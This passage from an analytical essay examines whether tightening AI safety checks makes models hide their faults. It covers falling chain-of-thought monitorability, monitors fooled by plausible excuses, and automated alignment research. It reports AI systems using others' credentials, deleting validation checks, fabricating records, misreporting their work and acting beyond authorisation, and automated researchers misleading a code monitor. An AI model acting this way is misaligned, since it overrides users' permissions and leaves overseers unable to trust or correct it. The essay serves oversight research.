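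OpenAI also searches for faults outside its fixed tests. According to Infobae, it gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power for this search. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, or fabricated records without telling the user. These findings show that the fixed tests leave gaps, but we can't tell from them whether the gaps grew when OpenAI tightened the tests.

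### Is written reasoning becoming less useful?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, because it may reveal a plan to cheat that isn't visible in the final answer. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour this way.

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising particular thoughts in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide its intentions instead of giving them up, thezvi reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI therefore says in its September 2026 guidelines that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express.

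OpenAI had not always kept to this, having accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Monitorability has since fallen anyway. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. By September 2026, the documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

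Astra's behaviour improved at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

We would expect both less misbehaviour on tests and less revealing reasoning if tighter checks had taught a model to hide its faults. If the flags came from a monitor that relied on the reasoning, they could have declined partly because the monitor missed more cases. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor catches 90 cases with Sol but only 45 with Astra. The flags would halve even though both models misbehaved equally often. However, OpenAI found evasion mostly when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the monitor's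 catch rate seems unlikely to drop that much in ordinary work.

Changes in training and design unrelated to safety checks are also a good explanation for why models become harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), studied two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning were better at solving problems without written reasoning, as were models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve models' control over what their reasoning contains.

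These abilities are imperfect indicators of monitorability. But most of the changes that improve them are part of making models more capable, so Astra's reasoning might have become harder to monitor even if OpenAI hadn't changed its safety checks. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it includes both ordinary tasks and safety training. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the additional safety checks.

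Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help, either. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This may be because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the result or give the number of records, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

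OpenAI seems to take the decline seriously. In December 2026 it proposed that companies should meet safety criteria focused on monitorability before their models pass a first agreed limit on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Fixes that held on unseen tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can remove a problem instead of hiding it from one test. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as an automated researcher and invented training methods for smaller models. It targeted ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

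For each failure, Claude tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once, knowing which benchmarks they were but not seeing their questions. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which heavily penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

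The important test was another benchmark, which Claude never saw and was never told about. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. The improvements also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better on almost every failure when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns.

The size of the improvement varied. On deception, the example Anthropic emphasises, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, though this was measured on the benchmarks they were trying to improve. The best of many noisy attempts also tends to look better than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison with human researchers.

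Training against a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised. Similarly, in the earlier Anthropic study, chat-style safety training worked only in chat, while more varied training also worked elsewhere. A narrow check seems to produce a narrow improvement, but when several different checks target the same fault, the model can learn the general behaviour more easily than it can learn each test separately.

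Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that another automated system reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). So the result doesn't depend on a single research project.

### What the hidden benchmark could not test

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues treated each failure separately, so a method that reduced sycophancy could have increased deception without losing any points. This is the kind of shift accounting researchers look for. Chen and colleagues knew about this danger, and when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, they addressed all ten failures together. They rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of tests, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests.

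Some of the methods failed these conditions, so side effects do occur. But the best method that passed used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore improve many behaviours together, at least when it measures all of them.

They did not test whether the fixes would last if the model then went through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap here, because such training would restore the pressure for a high score. A fix might hold on an unseen benchmark right after training but wear off once cheating was rewarded again.

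The automated researchers were also under pressure to score well, and 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and rejected any that used benchmark data. In ten methods, the researchers imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight they tried to mislead it about a banned plan. (Some methods did both or also involved other cheating.) None of these methods reached the top three.

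The most common trick, in 26 cases, was to resubmit the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A monitor that checked the code for forbidden data would not catch this, because the code itself was fine. It was the only trick that succeeded, and it put one method in the top three. Most of the cheating was therefore of a kind that the code check did not cover. That looks like substitution, but only a comparison with automated researchers working without such a monitor could show that the monitor caused it.

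*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a broader objection to relying on automated fixes. It warns that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The warning mainly concerns tasks whose results are hard to judge. Deception and sycophancy are among the easier cases because they have benchmarks, so success with them is weak evidence that automated fixes would work on faults nobody has yet learned to measure.

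### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had found problems. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

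The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the idea that checks only teach models to look good. The model did not conceal its faults well enough to pass, and OpenAI acted on the results at some commercial cost. In the cost model, OpenAI corresponds to the manager who reports the shortfall. One cancelled release can't tell us how often a developer would make the same choice, but we would have much more reason to distrust internal checks if they never found anything.

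Another part of the story does resemble a shift from one fault to another. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If training rewards a model for finishing, the model may finish some tasks by doing things the user never authorised. In that case, training against laziness would have increased unauthorised actions.

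That explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI did not know why the model had got worse when it cancelled the release, and it planned to investigate and do more training on the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Also, laziness is a failure to be useful, so trying to reduce it isn't quite the same as tightening a safety check. If the problem did move, it moved to behaviour that OpenAI was already testing. Jain acknowledged a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

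OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These checks begin during training, so they can catch a fault before the model is finished, but they also give the model more chance to adapt to them.

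GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, UA.News reports. This outside test result is impressive, but it is early and incomplete evidence of the effect of tighter checks because it measures cheating on the task. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it exceeded its authority and misreported its work, and a model could cheat less without improving on either of those.
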